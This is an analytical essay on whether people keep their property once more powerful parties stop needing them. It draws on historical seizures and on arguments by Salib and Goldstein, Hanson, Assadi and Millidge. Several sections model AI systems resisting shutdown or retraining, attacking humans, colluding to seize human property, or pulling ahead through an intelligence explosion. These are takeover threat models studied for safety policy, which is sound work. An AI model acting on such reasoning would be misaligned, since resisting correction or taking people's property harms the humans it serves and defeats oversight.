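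In early 1921 peasants in Tambov province were in revolt, and in March sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled. That month Lenin replaced grain seizures with a tax paid in grain. The government cut its target from 6.9 million tons to 3.9 million and let peasants sell what they had left after the tax. In October he told party officials that their defeat on the economic front was worse than any the White generals had inflicted. By 1928 national income was nearly 10% above its 1913 level, though Markevich and Harrison find that income per head was still about 3% below. Peace would have brought some recovery even without these changes.

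Olson's theory fits both the seizures and the retreat from them. In October 1919 a White army was within about 350 kilometres of Moscow, and a government that might not survive the winter had little reason to worry about the next harvest. The seized grain fed the Red Army, which won the war. Once the Bolsheviks expected to stay in power, they needed farmers who would plant. The rebels also helped bring about the retreat, since Lenin might have waited longer without them.

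The peasants' security lasted less than a decade. From 1929 Stalin forced them into collective farms, where the state could watch the fields and take the grain directly. The state roughly doubled the amount of grain it collected between 1928 and 1931, though the harvest did not grow, and millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933. Soviet leaders still needed the peasants' work, but they could now get it without letting the peasants keep their property.

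### Trading with AIs instead of fighting them

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a legal argument that relies on usefulness to keep the peace between humans and AI systems. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. They assume that its goals differ somewhat from ours and that it is about as powerful as humanity, though it could be considerably weaker or stronger.

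Under present law such a system would be its maker's property. The company would want to shut down or retrain an AGI that pursued goals of its own, and the police would take the company's side. The AGI could pursue its goals only by resisting. Salib and Goldstein give the choices these values, with the AIs' payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
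| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AIs attack in either case, and humans reason the same way. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to attack.

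A right not to be deleted does not reliably help either. If it gives obedient AIs 1,500 and leaves humans, who still control their work, with 3,500, the AIs would rather obey than fight. But if a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to share. They must give the AIs more than 1,000 to stop them rebelling, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs also have reason to doubt the promise, because the more generous it is, the less humans keep.

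Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforceable contracts, even a small trade like this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. A court that makes cheats pay changes the result. In this table the buyer's payoff comes first:

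| Buyer | Seller | No contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not pay | Does not deliver | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Does not pay | Delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Pays | Does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Pays | Delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

A gain of 3 is tiny next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001. The large game then looks like this:

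| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs keep trading** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but still does best by attacking first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and argue that granting the rights early would signal that humans mean to trade.

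They leave out discounting (the lower weight people give to later gains) and write that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very light. Gains of 3 a round, each worth δ times as much as the one before, add up to at most 3/(1 − δ), however long the trading lasts. This limit is more than 5,000 only if a round's delay reduces a gain's value by less than 0.06%. That allows a plausible discount of about 20% a year if trades are daily, but almost no discount if they are yearly.

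A risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that AIs will stop needing anything from people, all future trade is worth only 3,000 to them, and attacking is better. The payoffs are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little. But an AI that expects to stop needing people soon has much less reason to remain peaceful today.

The evidence that trade brings peace is encouraging but mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. They also cite a review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. But the Waikato tribes of New Zealand traded with the settlers for two decades and still lost their land.

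Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win at almost no cost and had no use for people. To delay the arrival of such an AI, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or even to get better at tasks that people still do best. Such a rule would keep people useful, but it would have to be enforced against AIs that tried to break it and companies that would profit from helping them.

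### What people could still sell

Olson's ruler, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's elite, and Salib and Goldstein's AIs all hold back because the weaker side produces something they want. People may remain useful in this way for a while because they are better than AI at some jobs. Salib and Goldstein mention folding laundry, which language models still failed at in the simulated robot tests of late 2026. But they expect AI to do every job better eventually, and from then on their argument relies on comparative advantage.

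In one example, Alice is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is better at tax, but doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. An AI that is better than people at everything could have the same reason to hire them. It may never run short of time, because it can copy itself, but it could run short of computer chips, and a chip that is controlling a repair robot can't be used for research at the same time.

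The value of chip time also caps the wage. Suppose an AI can service ten server racks for each hour of chip time, and a person can service one rack an hour. If an hour of chip time is worth $20 in research, servicing a rack costs the AI $2, so it will pay a person at most $2 an hour.

| | Value of an hour of chip time | Highest hourly wage | Living costs per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | $2 | $1 |
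| AI research becomes more valuable | $200 | $20 | $1 |
| AIs also bid up land and energy | $200 | $20 | $30 |
| Chips become plentiful | $1 | $0.10 | $1 |

The second row is the hopeful case, in which people grow rich because AI is so productive. In the last two rows, comparative advantage still guarantees a wage at which both sides would gain from an hour's work, but nobody could live on it.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the feed and the land needed to grow it.

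Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if AIs are short of energy, they will do the work themselves and "let humans starve in the dark". They reply that a very capable AI might help to build fusion reactors, and that its scarce resource might then be chips, which people do not need to survive. But cheap energy would also make chips cheaper to produce and run, which would lower the highest wage an AI would pay. People would be better off only if their living costs fell faster than that wage.

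Unlike horses, people can own land and grow their own food on it. They could also live on rent or dividends without selling their labor. But both options assume that their property is secure, which is the point in question. These owners could not rely on being useful to the strong to protect their property, though fear of setting a precedent might still deter the strong from taking it.

Owners can be useful as investors as well as workers. Olson mostly had investors in mind, who save and choose what to build. If AI chose investments better than people do, and a ruler could reinvest the profits himself, output would stay about the same after he took the owners' shares. Competition between countries would still help owners who had not yet invested, because they could take their money elsewhere. Olson notes that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies. Competition would help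 owners less once they had put their money into something they couldn't move, such as a power station.

### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Some governments already rely on income that requires little work from their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future with AGI to states that rely on oil. A government that depends on taxpayers has reason to educate them and keep them content, while one that depends on oil needs only people to run the wells and enough guards. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way.

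In the 2000s, oil raised Equatorial Guinea's average income to the level of some European countries, but a 2006 survey found that about three quarters of the population was poor.

The usual counterexample is Norway, which found oil in 1969 and has saved much of the income in a public fund. Norway had been a democracy for generations by then, so its voters already controlled the government that received the money. Its example suggests that countries could share the income from AI if strong institutions are in place before the money arrives and still have power afterwards.

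Other critics doubt that oil is to blame. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. They argued that countries with oil and dictators often had the dictators first. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the data in 2014 and found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. By then many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies, so the profits went to the rulers. If the same holds for AI, its effect on democracy depends largely on whether its profits go to one government or company or to many competing ones. AI models are easier to copy than oil fields, which is a reason for hope, but the chips and power stations they need are not.

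The argument that companies will always need customers holds only for customers who have something to offer in return. A company that has to give people the money to buy its products would be no poorer without them. It could sell to other companies and to governments, or use its machines to make what its owners want.

The Gulf monarchies are a harder case for the argument about usefulness. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work, often for low pay, and many have to leave when their jobs end. Citizens do much less of the work and live far better. So people can be rich without being productive, and productive work doesn't guarantee security. Gulf rulers treat citizens well partly because they want their loyalty and because discontented citizens could overthrow them. A ruler with automated guards would have less reason to fear that. Even now, citizens'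 benefits depend on a status that the ruler can take away. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and over the following year his government stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship.

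## Whether fear of being next protects the weak

A bank could probably empty the account of a confused old man without his noticing. It doesn't, partly because its other customers might find out and move their money. Their fear of being next protects him even if he brings the bank no profit and can't afford a lawyer. If AI systems had a similar reason to leave people's property alone, people might keep their property even after AI systems became better than them at fighting and working.

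### From Hanson's retirees to Assadi's Alaskans

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop shortly before had agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought it mattered more that they obey the law. He wrote that someone choosing a country to retire to looks for friends, low prices and safety from thieves, and cares much less about what the locals believe. People left far behind by robots would be in a similar position, and could live comfortably in a strange world if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

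Hanson developed the idea in a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written about conflicts between people and superintelligent machines. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson (2012) compares these to ordinary conflicts between generations. Workers save for a retirement in which they will be weak and unproductive, and rely on younger strangers to honour those savings. He notes that in rich countries the strangers usually do, though crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation reduce the savings' value. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he concludes that the most promising way to limit such conflicts is to enforce retirement contracts strictly and for everyone. Our successors would then hesitate to break their contracts with us, for fear of "further unraveling" in a practice that holds their own society together.

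Hanson's book *The Age of Em* applies this to emulations, software copies of human brains that run much faster than the originals. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that emulations would live through thousands of years in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be around 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what came after the first year or two.

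Caplan's figure depends on the risk being the same in every generation. If respect for contracts became more entrenched with time, as Hanson hopes, the risk would fall. If it started at 0.5% and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed 1%. But if one generation broke the practice, the next would presumably have less reason to keep to it.

Patel makes a related case in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on his website, Dwarkesh. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it in taxes that support old people. Few would give that much to strangers out of kindness, but paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. Patel thinks AIs would accept human laws and taxes for the same reason if the burden was moderate, but would leave or rebel at a tax rate of 99%. The comparison omits two things that help pensioners: they vote, and the workers who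 support them expect to grow old. A commenter on the essay argues that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power.

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, considers a future in which people do nothing useful and live entirely on what they own. He still expects AIs to leave them alone, provided the AIs have property too. His argument doesn't depend on votes or kindness, or on AIs wanting to go on buying human labour, which is why they keep the peace in Salib and Goldstein's argument.

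Assadi's main example in *The case for AI property rights* is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding the federal government's share. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main restraint is that everyone else would wonder who was next. Even people who kept their own property would suffer, because others would work and invest less. The security of property is therefore a focal point, which AIs would uphold because each relies on the others to uphold it.

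### How much risk a seizure is worth

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose people hold a share s of all wealth and AIs hold the rest. The AIs consider seizing the people's share and dividing it in proportion to what each AI already has. An AI that holds a fraction a of the AIs' wealth would go from a(1 − s) to a. Let q be the added risk that it later loses everything because seizure has become normal. The AI can then expect a(1 − q) on average, so seizure pays if

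a(1 − q) > a(1 − s), which means q < s

| Share held by people (s) | How much richer each AI becomes | Added risk at which seizure stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Alaska is near the bottom of the table, and its $1 trillion is about 0.6% of the roughly $180 trillion that American households own, or some $3,000 for each other American. It would be foolish for them to take it if doing so added even a 1% chance of losing everything.

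Assadi expects AIs to earn more than people, invest their earnings, and so eventually own most property. On these numbers, people would become safer as their share shrank, provided that q did not shrink with it. If their share were 1%, a 1% fall in the value of everything else would also cancel the gain.

But if a seizure adds no risk and does no damage, even a one-in-a-million share of wealth is worth taking. The added risk depends on the chance that the seizure starts a general collapse of property rights and the chance that a particular AI would lose everything in that collapse. Suppose the second chance is one in five. If people hold 1% of wealth, that AI should hold back only if robbing them has more than a 5% chance of starting a collapse.

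The gain comes at once, but the loss may come decades later. An AI that gives the loss a quarter of the weight it gives the gain would accept four times as much added risk as one that weighs them equally. The risk also differs from one AI to another. If people hold 10%, an AI facing an added risk of 15% would oppose the seizure, while a stronger one facing 2% would favour it.

### Cutting out the useless

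On AXRP, Filan raised the most direct objection with Assadi. If weaker AIs do some of the work, the best AIs do the rest and people do none, the AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. An AI that still earned wages would have little to fear from that rule, and the robbery would not reduce the economy's output.

Assadi replies that newer models will one day make the weaker AIs useless too, and they will then live on their savings, as people do. An AI that foresees this has reason to oppose any rule that lets the productive rob the idle. Assadi anticipates the objection that upgrades could keep AIs from becoming obsolete, and asks why engineers couldn't keep upgrading people too. Filan thinks upgrading people would be harder, because designers can build an AI to be easy to modify, but the brain didn't evolve to be.

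The argument from obsolescence is weaker if progress ever ends. Suppose everyone knows that the tenth generation of AIs will be the last. With no successor to fear, it can safely take the ninth generation's property. The ninth generation knows that it will lose its property whatever it does, so it gains nothing by sparing the eighth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so the first gains nothing by sparing people. Pension schemes in which each generation supports the one before it have the same problem, but they can survive as long as nobody knows which generation will be the last.

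Filan thinks progress could eventually stop, once designers had got everything they could out of each atom. Assadi answers that demand would still change. The AIs that are best at making Silly Bandz, rubber bracelets that were once a craze, might not be the best at making whatever comes next. AIs would therefore still have some fear of becoming obsolete, though less if they could easily retrain for the next craze.

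Assadi has a different reply for AIs that will never become obsolete. In Filan's example, the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best AIs rob people, the weaker ones may demand higher wages to make up for the danger, or stop working, which Assadi calls a general strike. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth, total wealth is five times annual output, and the weaker AIs' wages take up 40% of output. The best AIs would gain at most 5% of a year's output by robbing people. A 5% raise for the weaker AIs would then cost the best ones 2% of output every year, leaving them worse off within three years.

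Filan points out that the best AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi says that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, so the best AIs would have to build replacements. A strike therefore protects people only if the weaker AIs are hard to replace and see an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

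How people treat animals gives some idea of how strong this fear might be. Filan asks why people don't spare pigs to set a good example for AIs. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone's rights, and that most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge them. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and most of them still aren't vegetarian, though Filan thinks vegetarians are more common among them than in the general population.

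Both men also worry about a chain reaction. If each of a hundred AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of trying to take someone's property, the chance that at least one would try would be 39%. The rest would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers on Cherokee land. The government had enough troops to do that but used them to remove the Cherokee instead.

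### One AI far ahead

Assadi considers three other focal points that AIs might settle on: property only for a single superintelligent AI, property only for those with a superhuman ability to coordinate, and property for all AIs but not for people. He concedes that his argument fails in the first case. An AI that needs no one else has no reason to care what others conclude from its behaviour. The same is true of a closely coordinated group of AIs that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

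He thinks this would probably require a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips do more research. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates until it meets some physical limit. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows.

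Estimates of r vary widely. Assadi most trusts the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which is also the lowest he considers. Estimates for crop yields are usually below 1, and those for semiconductors are between 2.5 and 5. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r is above 1 for recent AI, but chips and data were growing alongside research in that period. In an explosion, the stock of chips would be nearly fixed and the AI would have to generate its own data, which works for chess but not for geography. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%.

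He made that estimate around the start of 2026, and later evidence suggests it is too low. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR (2026) had already criticised the company in May for a risk assessment that overlooked how much AI might speed up research. But Anthropic was adding computing power throughout, so we cannot infer r for a fixed stock of chips from METR's estimate. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, also points out that other work can limit the gains from faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and she cannot do the other half any faster, even instant coding would only double her output. Nobody has yet measured the feedback under the conditions that worried Assadi, so it is hard to say how far his estimate should rise.

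One party could also get far ahead without a software explosion, for example if it bought most of the world's new chips or if a government merged the leading companies. There may also be far fewer owners than AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, count all copies that work towards the same end as one AI. If a million copies of one model shared the same goals, none would need to fear that the others would rob it.

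On AXRP, Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% even if governments give AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that quickly pulls ahead of everyone.

### Titles that only AIs respect

AIs with a superhuman ability to coordinate could agree among themselves to rob everyone else. Assadi thinks they would still have trouble trusting one another. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach an agreement if they hide what they know or cannot commit to keeping the agreement. Two AIs might jointly build a third, a "treaty bot", to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. People couldn't join such arrangements,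 because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi replies that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though it coordinates far better than he does. But Amazon doesn't control the police, and a government protects the seller from it. People could not count on that protection if AIs ran the police and the courts.

The last alternative is the most worrying because it requires no unusual abilities. Simon Lermen accepts that AIs might be better off recognising one another's property than fighting over it, much as countries benefit from international law. But people would not be parties to that agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with their example of a farmer whose neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

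Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against people, because most divisions between groups never lead to war and rival coalitions might each contain both AIs and people. He thinks denying AIs rights is the most likely way to unite them. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people regardless of what they had done, as in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti. Hanson likewise wants to make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent by using the same institutions to settle disputes among people, among machines, and between the two.

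We cannot yet test how AIs would see a seizure aimed only at people, but governments have often taken one group's property while other owners looked on. War Communism is a poor test because it threatened nearly every owner in Russia at once. Cherokee removal is a better one, and white farmers in Georgia do not seem to have felt less secure because of it. Two European seizures are better tests still, because the victims lived under the same law as their neighbours.

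### The English monasteries

In 1535 England and Wales had about 800 monasteries, nunneries and friaries, with perhaps 10,000 members. These houses owned about a fifth of the land, though estimates vary widely, and their income was comparable to the Crown's ordinary revenue. By the spring of 1540 Henry VIII had closed them all.

An Act of 1536 gave Henry VIII every monastery with an income below £200 a year, on the grounds that the monks in small houses lived sinfully. The Act said that religion was "right well kept and observed" in the great monasteries. More than two dozen abbots of such monasteries sat in the House of Lords, but the bill still passed. That autumn some 30,000 people in the north of England revolted, partly to save the monasteries. Henry's commanders made promises to get them to go home, and after fresh disturbances he had about 200 people executed.

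From 1538, royal commissioners collected deeds of surrender from the large monasteries, in which the monks declared they were giving up their property freely. The abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester did not sign, and in 1539 the government hanged them for treason. An Act of that year confirmed the king's title to everything the monks had surrendered or would surrender. Most monks received a pension, often about £5 a year, but friars usually got little or nothing.

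The land went first to the Crown, but Henry needed money for wars with France and Scotland. By his death in 1547 he had sold or given away more than half of it, mostly to gentry, courtiers, officials and merchants. These new owners became a powerful obstacle to giving it back. When Henry's Catholic daughter Mary restored the pope's authority in 1554, Parliament agreed only after the pope's representative promised that the owners could keep the land.

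Other religious owners were right to worry. In the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey had closed about thirty small monasteries, with the pope's permission, to pay for two colleges. The government closed the small monasteries in 1536 and the large ones later, and in 1547 it took the endowments of more than 2,000 chantries, which were foundations that paid priests to pray for the dead. Henry and his successors also pressed bishops into unfavourable exchanges of land. The abbots in the House of Lords in 1536 were in the same position as Assadi's weaker AIs.

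Lay owners had much less to fear. The Acts protected leases and annuities that laymen held from the monasteries. Buyers commonly paid around twenty times a property's yearly income, about the usual price of land, so they probably didn't expect the Crown to take it back. Henry did seize the estates of nobles convicted of treason, but English kings had done that for centuries.

The economy did not collapse after the Crown seized the monasteries' land, either. In 2021 the economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer compared English parishes by their monastic income in 1535. Parishes with more monastic income later had more gentry, more agricultural patents and more textile mills. Expropriation may have helped growth there, because it put land on the market that the monasteries had seldom sold.

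### "Aryanization" in Nazi Germany

Assadi cites an example from Nazi Germany, the Lutheran pastor Martin Niemöller, who is known for the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller at first supported Hitler but turned against the government when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people protect themselves by not violating the rights of others. The history of property in Germany only partly supports this conclusion.

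Germany had about half a million Jews in 1933, less than 1% of its population, and they owned about 100,000 businesses. The Nazis called the transfer of this property to non-Jews "Aryanization." In the early years most transfers were formally voluntary sales, but boycotts, threats and the loss of customers forced owners to sell at low prices. By April 1938 fewer than 40,000 of the businesses remained in Jewish hands. That month the government ordered Jews with assets worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks to register them. The registered assets, including those in recently annexed Austria, totaled about 7 billion Reichsmarks after debts.

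Open compulsion followed the pogrom of November 1938. The government fined the Jews a billion Reichsmarks as "atonement" for their supposed hostility to Germany. A separate decree made Jewish owners pay to repair the damage Nazi mobs had done to their shops and homes. The government also banned Jews from running shops and workshops, and from December officials could order them to sell land and businesses. Emigrants lost much of what remained through an exit tax and ruinous exchange rates. A decree of November 1941 stripped Jews living abroad of their citizenship and property. The government counted Jews as living abroad if it deported them across the border, so the decree covered most of those it was deporting to be murdered.

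Many people gained. The Treasury took the fines and taxes, party officials took bribes and commissions, and competitors bought firms cheaply. Ordinary families bought the furniture and clothes of deported Jews at auctions held by the authorities. The historian Frank Bajohr estimates that more than 100,000 people in and around Hamburg did so.

Some non-Jewish owners did become victims. The government seized the property of trade unions and the Communist Party in the spring of 1933, before it took most Jewish property. That year it also forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to give up his patents and control of his company. In 1940 and 1941 it confiscated some 300 monasteries and other Catholic institutions, and Hitler stopped this only after bishops protested. The steel magnate Fritz Thyssen had helped finance the Nazi Party, but he broke with Hitler and fled in 1939. The government confiscated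 his fortune and later sent him to a concentration camp.

Most non-Jewish owners, however, kept their property for as long as the regime lasted. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner showed in 2006 that industrial firms stayed largely in private hands and could usually refuse a government contract. The state often had to offer subsidies or guaranteed sales to get the factories it wanted. It controlled prices, raw materials and dividends, but these owners had little reason to think they would lose their firms as Jewish owners had.

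The expulsions damaged the economy. Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger found in 2021 that German companies that lost Jewish managers suffered a lasting fall in share price compared with other companies. The losses came to about 1.8% of national income. But these losses came from losing skilled people. A comparison between companies cannot detect a fear that affected all of them equally, so the study doesn't show whether other owners were also frightened.

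The German case also weakens the hope that people would be safe if their property were thoroughly mixed with that of AIs. Jews and non-Jews had lived under one property law for generations and owned many companies together. In June 1938 a decree declared a company Jewish if Jews held more than a quarter of its capital or half of its votes, or if a single Jew sat on its board. Henry VIII's Parliament had likewise separated the monks' titles from laymen's leases on the same fields. An AI could presumably write such definitions faster than a government can.

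Many people who bought Jewish property later had to return it or pay for it, because Germany lost the war and the Western Allies required restitution. Others lost their own homes and businesses to bombing, or to the Soviet occupation in the east. A government willing to rob and murder one group also endangered its other subjects, though mainly by leading them into war. Other AIs might likewise distrust an AI that robbed people, if they thought the robbery revealed something about its character.

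### When a seizure reassures the ruler's friends

Two cases are too few to establish how owners usually react. The political scientist Michael Albertus has studied the question across many countries, mostly through land reform. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), he found that autocrats carried out most of the large land redistributions in Latin America over the past century, and that the pattern extends well beyond the region. Autocrats were most likely to take land when their supporters were not large landowners and when no parliament or court was strong enough to stop them.

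In 2012 Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that Latin American dictators who seized property from established elites between 1950 and 2002 tended to stay in power longer than those who did not. A new dictator's supporters worry that he will abandon them for the old elite. Once he has taken that elite's estates and banks, he can hardly turn to it for help, so his supporters can trust him more. The direction of causation is uncertain, since dictators who already felt secure may have been more willing to take on rich enemies.

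General Juan Velasco seized power in Peru in 1968, and the next year his government began breaking up the great estates. The military government took about nine million hectares in all and paid largely in bonds that inflation later made almost worthless. Velasco's fellow officers had no reason to see this as a threat, since few of them came from the landowning families and the reform destroyed the group most able to challenge them.

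In the earlier calculation, q would then be negative. A seizure that makes the strong trust one another more is worth carrying out even if the victims own almost nothing. AIs might value a seizure for building this trust if some of them could otherwise side with people against the rest. If people were too weak to be useful allies, an AI that helped rob them would not show its loyalty to the other AIs by doing so.

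Peru's peasants did not become secure owners either. Most received land only as members of state-supervised cooperatives and could not sell it or borrow against it. In *Property without Rights* (2021), Albertus found that governments which redistributed land often withheld full title because farmers who depend on officials for credit, seed and permission to stay are easier to control.

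## Losing property while the law is obeyed

Many of Peru's peasants farmed land they did not fully own. People can also have full legal title to something that has lost its value or that somebody else controls. In a world of very capable AI, owners could lose a great deal this way, even if nobody seized their houses or cancelled their shares.

### An aristocracy that owned most of the capital

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, considers a peaceful future in which people do no useful work and live as rentiers from what they own. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and running the government. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so aristocrats seemed well placed to own them too. Yet they lost their dominance within a century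 or two, even in countries that had no revolution.

Part of his explanation is that capital changed form. Piketty estimates that land made up nearly two thirds of national wealth in Britain and France in the eighteenth century, whereas farmland makes up less than 2% today. Many aristocrats kept their land, but other kinds of capital came to be worth far more. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power and AI systems, and people who own today's kinds may be slow to switch.

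Investors could try to protect themselves by indexing, or owning a slice of everything. Millidge thinks this is hard when most growth comes from new firms, because index funds mainly hold large, established ones. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of every existing company, and together the companies are worth 100. Over twenty years they double in value, while new companies worth 300 appear. Her share of the total falls from 10% to 4%. She can buy into the new companies once they are listed, but by then the price reflects most of their growth. Some new companies never need much outside money, just as many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory and paid for the next out of profits.

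Newcomers also captured value because they knew more than the old owners did. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything beyond a bare living. He had little idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner paid an ordinary rent and kept the rest. Human investors would know even less about a business designed and run by AIs, so the AIs might keep some of its earnings and invest them.

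The table shows how such losses add up as total wealth doubles ten times. In each doubling, existing owners get a fixed share of the new wealth and newcomers get the rest. Those newcomers count as existing owners in the next doubling.

| Part of new wealth that existing owners get | Original owners' share after ten doublings | Original owners' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,024 times |
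| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 times |
| 10% | 0.25% | 2.6 times |

Millidge writes that owners cannot keep control of a growing economy unless they capture all of the new value. That is true in the very long run, but if only 1% of the new value went to others, the owners would still hold 95% of the economy after it had grown a thousandfold. His argument therefore depends on a large share going to others. He thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value.

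Rudolf Laine reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of The Intelligence Curse. He expects AI that replaces labour to entrench whoever already has power. Millidge gives a reason to take this seriously when he notes that industrialists got good terms because few people had their skills, while many landowners had land to rent. If anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of a brilliant engineer, skill would be cheap and chips scarce, so chip owners should do well. A commenter on Millidge's essay adds that if AIs reliably worked for their owners, it would be as if a large share of the industrialists had devoted their lives to enriching the aristocracy. Owners would then lose little of their wealth unless AIs could own things or disobey. Millidge therefore wants to prevent AIs from supporting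 themselves and trading independently.

### What happened to Britain's peers

Britain is a good test of the comparison because nobody overthrew its aristocrats and the state has kept central records of what people leave when they die since 1858. In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the country's land. Cheap imported grain then drove down rents, and farmland lost almost two thirds of its value by the early twentieth century.

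Politics turned against the landowners as well. In 1894 a Liberal government introduced a new estate duty with a top rate of 8%. In 1909 the House of Lords, where the hereditary peers sat, rejected a budget that raised death duties and taxed land values. Two general elections followed in 1910, and before the second the king privately agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the existing ones if the Lords kept resisting. The Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act of 1911 by 131 votes to 114. It let the Commons pass tax bills without the Lords' consent, and most other bills after a two-year delay. The top rate of death duty reached 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950.

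Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, found that the peers' wealth did not follow farmland prices and began to decline only after the First World War. They used records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. The average estate fell by nearly £10 million, in 2018 prices, for peers who inherited their titles from 1920, the year the top rate doubled. Their earlier paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates the serious decline from the Second World War and notes that the wealth of businessmen who received new peerages masked the older families' losses between the wars. The dates may differ partly because of how the peers were counted, since many who inherited in the 1920s died in the 1940s or later.

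Both papers leave out land held in family settlements, which included many of the great estates, so they can't show how much those estates lost when farm prices collapsed. But they do suggest that the peers had other investments and kept up with the rest of the rich. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s, and the peers' fortunes shrank along with those of other rich people. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century into the Industrial Revolution.

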